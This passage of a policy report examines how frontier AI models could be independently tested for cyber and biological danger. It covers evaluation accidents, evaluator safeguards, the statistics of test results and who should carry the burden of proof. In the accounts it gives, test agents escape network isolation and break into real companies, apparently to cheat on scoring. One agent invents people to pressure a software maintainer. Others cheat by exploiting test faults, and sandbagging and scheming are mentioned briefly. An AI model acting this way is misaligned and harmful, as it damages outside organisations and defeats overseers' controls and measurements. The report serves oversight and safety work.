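| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

By July the cyber lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025. The lower end of AISI's new range comes from short hacking tasks and the upper end from simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warned that open models might not repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October fits that warning, although the two groups use different tests. Tom's Hardware speculates in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to advanced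 chips and to the outputs of American models.

A model half a year behind the most capable ones can still be dangerous. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI found that the model could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. The security company CrowdStrike has reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

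### Models published abroad

A national mandate has little direct power over a foreign company that puts a model's weights on the internet. Even if the company accepted the law, the compute thresholds might exempt it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 operations to train. That is about a seventeenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and below the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties.

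Governments can restrict the use of open-weight models at home. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely and much of this use is hard to track. Its chairman and the chairman of the House China committee want to ban such models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A ban could protect agencies from a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

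Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. One possible chokepoint is access to the advanced chips used to train models. Such controls can slow a developer down, but they don't establish whether its next model is safe to publish.

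The developer's own government has the most influence. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson connect the proposal to the reduced cyber abilities of recent Chinese models and to Alibaba's decision not to release the weights of its newest Qwen model. An agreement between governments on testing before publication would therefore do more than an American or European law alone, especially if critics are right that a strict mandate would push development abroad.

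A domestic mandate can still provide a warning. Evaluators could test foreign models as soon as the weights are public, without the developer's permission. They could also use results from closed models to estimate when open models will have the same abilities without safeguards. If they found in March that a closed model could take over a monitored hospital network, and open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, hospitals should prepare for an open model with that ability to appear between July and October. The law could require evaluators to send such findings straight to the agencies that protect hospitals and power grids.

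## Running the tests without causing harm

Evaluators can cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. In cyber tests, an agent told to attack a simulated network may attack a real one. Test material about dangerous subjects may also teach a reader how to do harm, mainly in biology. Both dangers grow when evaluators switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

### The accidents of 2026

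The largest accident happened in tests that OpenAI ran itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cyber evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The controls had failed weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during training, and a team at OpenAI noticed such access within days. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents got back online on 8 July. OpenAI's security alerts detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before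 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that they would also be scored on how they had found it. They broke into another company, which did not raise their scores.

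OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The testing firm Irregular had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

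In the most serious case, four runs attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator that does 10,000 runs has about a 35% chance of at least one breach, or 19% if the four runs against the same company count as one. These estimates are rough because the rate depends on the set-up, but a mandate would add many thousands of runs.

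The same fault at Irregular affected OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that an OpenAI model hacked a website that shared its name with a fictional target, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* reports that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Meta confirmed it that week. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July and that Google was the last to disclose, in September. Google's breach dated from May. Irregular would not say in August whether any other clients had been affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

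Government testers have had an accident too. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the 122 runs comparing two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

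AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and no agent broke out of the test environment. Nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, two days before AISI's agents began to misbehave.

### What an accredited tester should have to meet

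On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The National Law Review (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe them in detail. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A regulator could make the practices conditions of an evaluator's licence, but it would have to add specifics, such as those suggested in the right-hand column.

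| Precaution | What the practices recommend | What a licence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Access only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway; single-use machines where possible | A check before each series of tests that agents can reach nothing else |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network; keep logs out of the agent's reach; plant decoys that reveal an agent out of bounds | No run without a working monitor |
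| Power to stop a run | Shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | A maximum time from alert to shutdown, tested in drills |
| Restarting | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | Signed approval from a named executive |
| Incident reporting | Tell everyone affected, meet legal duties, and share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA | Fixed deadlines |
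| Outside review | Have independent auditors assess the controls and monitoring | A reviewer who sets the scope of the review |

Checking the network would have been the easiest way to prevent the Irregular breaches. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the machines were online, and a short connection test run from those machines would probably have revealed it.

Stopping a run has to be automatic. AISI shut everything down within an hour of its alert, but in Anthropic's case the malicious software reached 15 systems within an hour. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

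An automatic monitor will stop many harmless runs, which matters less in a test than in a product. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would stop about 1,400 to catch six breaches. Repeating them at $85 each, the price of a full-length attempt on UK AISI's range, would cost about $120,000. The evaluator has to repeat the stopped runs or report them separately, because counting them as failures would make the model look weaker than it is.

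A reporting duty also needs a broader trigger than the one in the practices, which define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits. Anthropic had told its models to break in and find a hidden string, and had set no limits on where to look, so a lawyer could argue that the breaches were not control incidents. Anthropic itself considers them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A law should require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system during a test, whatever the agent was told to do.

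Notification deadlines matter because victims often don't know they have been breached. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga notes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. He also objects that the NIST practices are written for laboratories and leave out their victims. The practices do ask operators to notify affected parties, but they give those parties no guidance. A deadline that runs only from discovery would give evaluators a reason not to look for breaches, so the law should also require them to review their records within a few days of each test.

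An outside review can miss important events if its scope is too narrow. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May and the first outage. METR has also discussed reviewing the Anthropic and AISI incidents, so much of the outside scrutiny of test accidents may come from one nonprofit that runs evaluations itself.

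These precautions would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI, which came from open connections that nobody was watching. They are less certain to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, because the agents there defeated existing controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told The Indian Express that "we don't know how to contain it, let alone how to safely test it." Her assessment is reasonable for the most capable agents but too pessimistic about ordinary configuration mistakes.

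### Realistic tests and safe ones

AISI had a good reason to leave internet access on. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test without internet access may underestimate how much a model would help them. But a model that looks for an unexpected route to its goal on the open internet may find one that involves a real person or company.

Clearer instructions help, but they can't replace isolation. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. AISI says it had not specifically told its agents to avoid this use of the internet, but OpenAI says both of its agent's unapproved actions broke the prompt's rules on internet access, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

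Some safety measures also make a test easier for a model to recognise. An obviously invented company name, for example, would protect real companies but reveal the test. The evaluator could instead choose an ordinary name and register the matching web address before the test. This costs a few dollars and would have prevented the coincidence behind two of the breaches.

Evaluators can learn from tasks that a model cannot solve. Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks on purpose and scores the techniques the model tries. But OpenAI and AISI both found that agents were more likely to go outside the limits of a test when a task seemed impossible. An evaluator can reduce the pressure to do so by letting the agent declare a task unsolvable and giving it credit when it is right.

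The best compromise seems to be to include a simulated outside world in the test. In September, The Next Web reported on a UK AISI test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, so the evaluators learned about a dangerous tendency without putting anyone at risk.

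A closed test environment takes work to build and will always lack something. Evaluators can save copies of web pages and software packages for agents to use, but the copies go out of date. Evaluators could therefore run every test in the closed environment first, then allow limited live internet access only if the result is close to a threshold and the missing tools might change it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

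### Who pays when a test harms a stranger

Martin lists legal liability among the questions that the Irregular incidents left open. In the United States, an injured company would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that the evaluator, the developer or both failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused its loss. Anti-hacking laws would be harder to apply because they generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access.

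The ten practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a tester that left its machines online and unmonitored would have trouble defending itself.

A court could easily find both companies at fault. In Anthropic's case, Irregular provided the environment, while Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards and wrongly told them in the prompt that they were offline. Both companies could have checked the connection or read the records sooner. A contract can divide the cost between them, but it can't limit what someone outside the contract may claim from either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to be clearer about incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

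Suppose an agent causes $20 million in damage, and a court holds the evaluator 70% responsible and the developer 30%. The evaluator owes $14 million but has only $2 million in insurance and other assets. In some states, the victim could collect the rest from the developer. In others, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim would receive $8 million. This problem is realistic because some evaluators are small companies. Irregular, for example, has only about 45 employees.

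A mandate should therefore make the developer compensate the victim in full and let it recover the evaluator's share afterwards. Evaluators should also have to carry insurance. However, making developers liable would lead them to favour evaluators who run mild tests. If the government assigned the evaluator, it would also be unfair to make the developer pay for the mistakes of an evaluator it didn't choose, and a public fund would be a better backstop.

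People harmed by a government test might have less recourse. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows negligence claims against the US government but exempts discretionary policy choices. If CAISI left internet access on to make a test realistic, the government could argue that this was such a choice.

### Which test items must stay secret

Evaluators have to keep biological test material secret for much longer than most cyber material. Once users have patched a software flaw, an evaluator can publish the test built on it. Until then, the evaluator must keep unknown flaws and working attacks secret. It should also keep the answers and the layout of its networks private for as long as it uses the test.

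In biology, evaluators should withhold hazardous questions, scoring guides that identify mistakes that would ruin an attempt, and lists of the steps where people usually fail. They should be most careful with their records of a helpful-only model's answers, because a good answer may explain a method that the question only hints at. Laboratory trials avoid some of this danger by using harmless materials, but the plans and advice they produce may still need protection.

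Secrecy also helps keep a test accurate. In July, OpenAI's agents read the paper and public code for the ExploitGym test, and the code made the answers easy to work out. Evaluators can still publish the subjects covered, the number of items, the scoring method, the computing budget, the human scores and a few harmless examples.

Some tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons or attackers, so the evaluators who run them need security clearances. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment is particularly helpful for these tests because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. But a developer without cleared staff may learn only that its model failed. The evaluator should give the developer an unclassified summary of the ability that caused concern and the safeguards that might address it.

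Someone with a security clearance to handle secrets may still design an unsound test. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outside party checks the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 for errors. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards.

Such a reviewer wouldn't have to repeat the whole evaluation. If a tenth of the items in a large test are faulty, checking 30 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer could also run the test on an older model with well-known abilities to see whether the score is plausible.

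The evaluator can prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before testing, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the test files that changes if anyone alters them. A cleared reviewer can later recalculate the hash from the files, compare it with the published one, and tell the public whether the two match without revealing the questions.

### Protecting a model in an evaluator's hands

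An unreleased helpful-only version is more useful to a thief than the finished product because the thief doesn't have to remove any refusals. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the weights stay there, but the developer may be able to read the secret test questions. If it runs on the evaluator's servers, the questions stay private, but the evaluator has to guard the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and argue that external evaluation can't work well without it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also treat the security of evaluators and of model data as one problem in remote testing.

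The evaluator has to guard against the model as well as outside thieves. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The federal practices single out two channels: copying a model's weights and running a model without monitoring.

Most cyber tests should probably run on the developer's servers, because an evaluation firm of 45 people is poorly placed to defend model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want. The developer might see the test questions, but evaluators often replace them anyway, and a contract could forbid the developer to keep or read the records, with an auditor to check. Classified biology questions stay dangerous if leaked, so it would make more sense to run those tests at a secure government facility that is disconnected from outside networks and erases its copy of the model afterwards.

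In either arrangement, an evaluator that suspects a theft should have to tell the developer immediately. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a theft would start only when the developer learned of it, so if the evaluator waited a week, the government might not hear about the theft for ten days.

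## From test results to a decision

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version did so in 6 of 10. A regulator with a 50% limit would pass the first version and stop the second, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the versions differ.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

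P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Evaluators use this formula to find a 95% confidence interval for p. The lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which k or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. When a model never succeeds, there is no lower end, so the table gives only the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

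| Result | True success rates it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 0 of 299 | up to 1% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would still appear about 37% of the time. Reliably telling a 30% rate from a 60% rate takes about 40 attempts per version, which would cost about $6,800 in total at $85 an attempt. Larger gaps can be detected with fewer attempts. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, measures whether a model can break through the kinds of software that confine an agent. GPT-6 Astra beat 10 of its 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol beat one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time.

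The calculation for a model that never succeeds is simpler. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives the highest plausible rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate, p, is 26%. At that rate, an attacker who also made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so ten failures are not very reassuring. To get p below 1%, evaluators need at least 299 attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up), all of them failures. If one attempt succeeds, they need 473. A large developer could afford 299 attempts, which would cost only about $25,000.

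These intervals cover only the task that the model repeated. Mythos Preview finished one of UK AISI's networks three times but got stuck in the office section of the other, and more attempts on the first would not have revealed that. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes, gives a different example, in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interval there, 74% to 89%, predicts the model's score on other questions of the same kind, because the evaluator sampled 100 different questions.

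With m tasks and n attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is roughly

SE = √(σ²/m + v/(mn))

where σ is how much the true success rate varies from task to task and v is the average chance variation within a task. Suppose the average rate is 50% and σ is 30 percentage points, which makes v 0.16. A hundred attempts at one task then give a standard error of 30 points. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give 10 points, and one attempt at each of a hundred tasks gives 5. Evaluators should therefore spend money on new tasks before they spend it on repeats. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of what attackers face. If none of the networks has defenders, a small standard error says nothing about defended ones.

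### One model, three time horizons

Scoring rules can change a result more than chance does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% success in three ways.

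| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the suspect attempts was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

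Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants working software, but when testing against a cyber threshold it can hide the ability in question. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both actions resemble break-ins. A cyber evaluator should score the assigned task strictly, report such break-ins separately as evidence of skill, then fix the fault and run the task again.

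METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests largely on evidence that METR didn't collect.

Genuine successes can also mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI explains that a model gets full credit for a software flaw if any of five attempts ends in full control of the program. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would, on average, earn full credit for about 97% of the flaws. The score is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could achieve with the model, but not of how reliably it succeeds.

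### Who has to prove what

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by verifying one success, but they can't rule the ability out, however many times the model fails. A law therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof when tests don't find a dangerous ability.

Suppose a law forbids release if a model can take over a defended network more than 20% of the time, and the evaluator reports 3 successes in 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%, so the test doesn't establish whether the model is over the limit. The developer may then release the model only if the law requires the regulator to prove danger, rather than requiring the developer to prove safety.

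The burden of proof also affects how willing a developer is to give the evaluator more access and computing time. A developer that benefits from doubt has little reason to offer more, but one that must remove doubt will want to. In this example, if the true rate were 30%, about 140 attempts would usually settle the matter, at a cost of roughly $12,000.

More test attempts won't remove all doubt, because evaluations also rest on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify these assumptions, for example that the threat model is complete, the proxy tasks are valid and elicitation was adequate. They believe developers can't yet justify many of them well. If they are right, a law that required literal proof of safety would block every capable model, including harmless ones. The law would have to state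 how much doubt it tolerates, for example by setting the highest success rate that the results may fail to rule out.

Lawmakers can assign the burden of proof without mentioning it. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline, so an unfinished review would count in the developer's favour. Companies can also be vague about the burden. OpenAI writes that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress, which suggests the developer has to show safety first. It then promises to slow or stop when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk, which could mean work continues until someone shows that the risk is unacceptable.

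### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI had to decide first whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, and then whether the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

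On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. On the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which has 20 recent browser flaws, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones. The most persuasive evidence came from tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts watched for safety but were not allowed to give the model any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser and, within 12 hours, gained full control of the operating system.

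Some of the evidence weighed against the designation. Irregular never saw Astra beat a fully hardened target, and the two systems in OpenAI's public account may not amount to the "many" the threshold requires. An outsider could reasonably call the case unproven. But OpenAI was right to make the designation without waiting for more proof, because it triggered stronger safeguards rather than a ban.

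The release decision required evidence that attackers could not access the product's dangerous abilities. Without any outer filters, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms, which had more access than a customer would, looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them.

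OpenAI also relied on restricting access. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw under the ordinary safeguards, compared with 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue.

An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on a confidential report, and OpenAI published a summary of it. Outsiders contributed tests, but no outsider had to agree to the decision. A mandate could at least require an independent evaluator to read the full report and give an opinion before release.

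### Scores, judgement and written arguments

A regulator could replace this kind of internal decision with a fixed score. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and developers could check their own models against it. But chance strongly affects results near the threshold. Suppose the regulator blocks any model that succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be blocked 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would pass 17% of the time. A developer that could submit three nearly identical versions of the second model would get at least one through 42% of the time. To prevent this, the regulator would have to combine results from similar versions.

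The threshold can also be little more than an informed guess. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for four biological design tests, relying partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and found three of the thresholds difficult to set. Astra fell short of all four, which is why OpenAI did not treat it as Critical for biology. On one test it scored 0.528, and the threshold was 0.600. If the experts had preferred 0.5, OpenAI would have faced a harder decision on the same evidence.

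Experts who weigh several kinds of evidence cope better with flawed tests. OpenAI's staff could discount a suspicious score of 100% and give more weight to a working attack on a real browser. But another panel might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and a company's own panel knows how much a delay would cost the company. A regulator that used a panel could have members record their views separately before they meet, and could publish any dissent.

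The remaining option is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, which puts the burden of justification on them.

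For example, a developer might argue that a criminal gang can't use its model to take over a hospital network, because the filters stop most attempts, the monitoring closes accounts before the gang can finish, and nobody can steal the weights. The evaluator then tries to refute each claim. If the evaluator can open new accounts faster than the monitoring closes them, the argument fails, even if the model did well on other tests.

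Outsiders have begun to do this work. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR has also reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. It published the reviews in October and November, which would be too late for a release decision in August. Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluators also centre on checking specific claims and publishing the results.

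Safety cases have their own weakness because the developer chooses the argument. The developer can leave out an inconvenient threat or bury a weak claim in 200 pages, and an evaluator with two weeks to review the case may fail to refute a false claim. The regulator should therefore specify the threats that every case must address.

Combining a fixed threshold with expert judgment would probably work best. A score above the threshold would automatically require stronger safeguards. The developer would then have to justify release in writing, the evaluator would try to refute the argument, and experts who don't work for the developer would decide whether it held up.

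### False alarms and missed dangers

How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on what it would do with it. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the average harm if someone releases a dangerous model unchecked, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent that harm. The precaution is worth taking if

q × L > C

If L is $5 billion, a delay that costs $100 million is worthwhile when q is above 2%, and extra monitoring that costs $10 million is worthwhile when q is above 0.2%. The same test result can therefore justify monitoring but not a delay. Nobody knows q or L precisely, but this difference in thresholds is why "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for tightening security but a poor one for banning a product.

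False alarms also harm people. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. If a regulator wrongly held back a model that finds software flaws, hospitals might take longer to fix those flaws. C should include that harm as well as the developer's lost sales.

A missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A developer that weighs only its own losses will set L too low and demand too much proof of danger before it acts. This is a good reason to let someone else set the standard. The regulator should also demand much stronger evidence of safety before an open release, because nobody can reverse it.

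### What the report contains, and how to contest it

The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which needs enough detail to fix any problems.

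Here is how a report on a hypothetical model might look under a rule that allows a success rate of at most 5%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Could five people with ordinary IT skills and $50,000 use this model to take over a monitored hospital network? |
| Model | Helpful-only version of 3 March, filters off. The developer plans to release a later version. |
| Results | Network A: 3 successes in 40 attempts (95% interval 2% to 20%). Network B: none in 40 (up to 7%). |
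| Scoring | Two more attempts on network A succeeded through a fault in the test. Counting them gives 5 in 40. |
| Contrary evidence | The developer's own team succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts on network A with different agent software. |
| Not tested | Fine-tuning, which the developer refused to allow. |
| Interests | The developer paid for the test and removed two paragraphs of trade secrets. It could not change the conclusions. |
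| Conclusion | The evaluator can neither show that the model exceeds the limit nor rule it out. |
| Changes | None since publication. |

The conclusion needs that third option because an evaluator that has to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" will pick one even when it is unsure, and its answer won't show the doubt. The law, rather than the evaluator, should determine what happens in doubtful cases.

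The entry on interests matters even when everyone behaves well. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A record of changes is useful because honest mistakes are common. For example, OpenAI set up a medical benchmark wrongly and corrected Astra's scores nearly three weeks after the model's release.

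A developer will sometimes have good grounds to contest a finding. The evaluator may have tested the wrong version, or counted an attack that worked only because of a fault in the simulated network. OpenAI found a similar fault in the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark that tests how well models find software flaws. The program could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added its own check and reported the fault to the benchmark's maintainer.

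The evaluator could send the developer a draft, allow, say, ten days for written objections, and give it access to the records of any runs it disputes. If they still disagreed, a second evaluator could repeat the test on fresh tasks. The regulator should then consider the valid attempts from both tests together. If the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in the first test and 2 of 10 in the second, the combined result is 8 of 20, and the developer shouldn't be able to keep only the second test. The developer should also have to keep the stronger safeguards in place until the dispute is resolved, so that it gains nothing from delay.

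Developers are unlikely to contest a result that wrongly clears their model, so someone else needs the right to contest it, such as a member of the evaluator's staff who disagrees with the report or a government agency with new evidence. The regulator could use the same procedure for these objections and publish each one with the evaluator's answer, after removing anything hazardous.

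## Who could do the evaluating, and on what terms

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private bodies would examine the largest developers, while the American AI Security Act would give the work to the NSA. Either way, evaluators would need staff who can build cyber ranges and others who understand dangerous viruses, including some of each with security clearances. No single organisation has enough of all these people today.

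### Who has tested what

CAISI and UK AISI have the longest public record of testing frontier models in both fields. In November 2024 they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those meant for apprentices. It did worse than human experts on biology questions but sometimes beat them when it had bioinformatics software.

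OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI also found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI's staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional hacking might have stopped after finding the flaws. OpenAI says CAISI had by then spent more than a year testing the company's models for cyber and chemical-biological abilities.

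The NSA has decades of experience breaking into and defending networks, but as a signals intelligence agency it has no similar expertise in biology. The American AI Security Act would also have it review whether models could help with biological weapons, so it would have to borrow scientists. The Energy Department's national laboratories could supply them, since they employ weapons scientists who already have clearances. Much of what the NSA and the laboratories do is secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well they would test a frontier model.

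Under the AI Act, the European AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office already buys some of its expertise from outside. METR, for example, has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Private evaluators already test for both risks. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for biological risks, and Irregular has tested several developers' models for cyber risks. The two evaluators that have attracted the most attention this autumn, METR and Apollo Research, mainly study other dangers. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Their skills would help a mandated evaluator catch a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests,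 but could not replace a virologist's expertise.

| Candidate | Cyber | Biology | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes | Yes | Congress | Small, with no permanent head |
| NSA | Long experience of real attacks | Would need other agencies' scientists | Congress | Secrecy |
| National laboratories | Some expertise | Cleared scientists | Mostly the Energy Department | Little public record with frontier models |
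| UK AISI | Yes | Yes | British government | No legal power over American companies |
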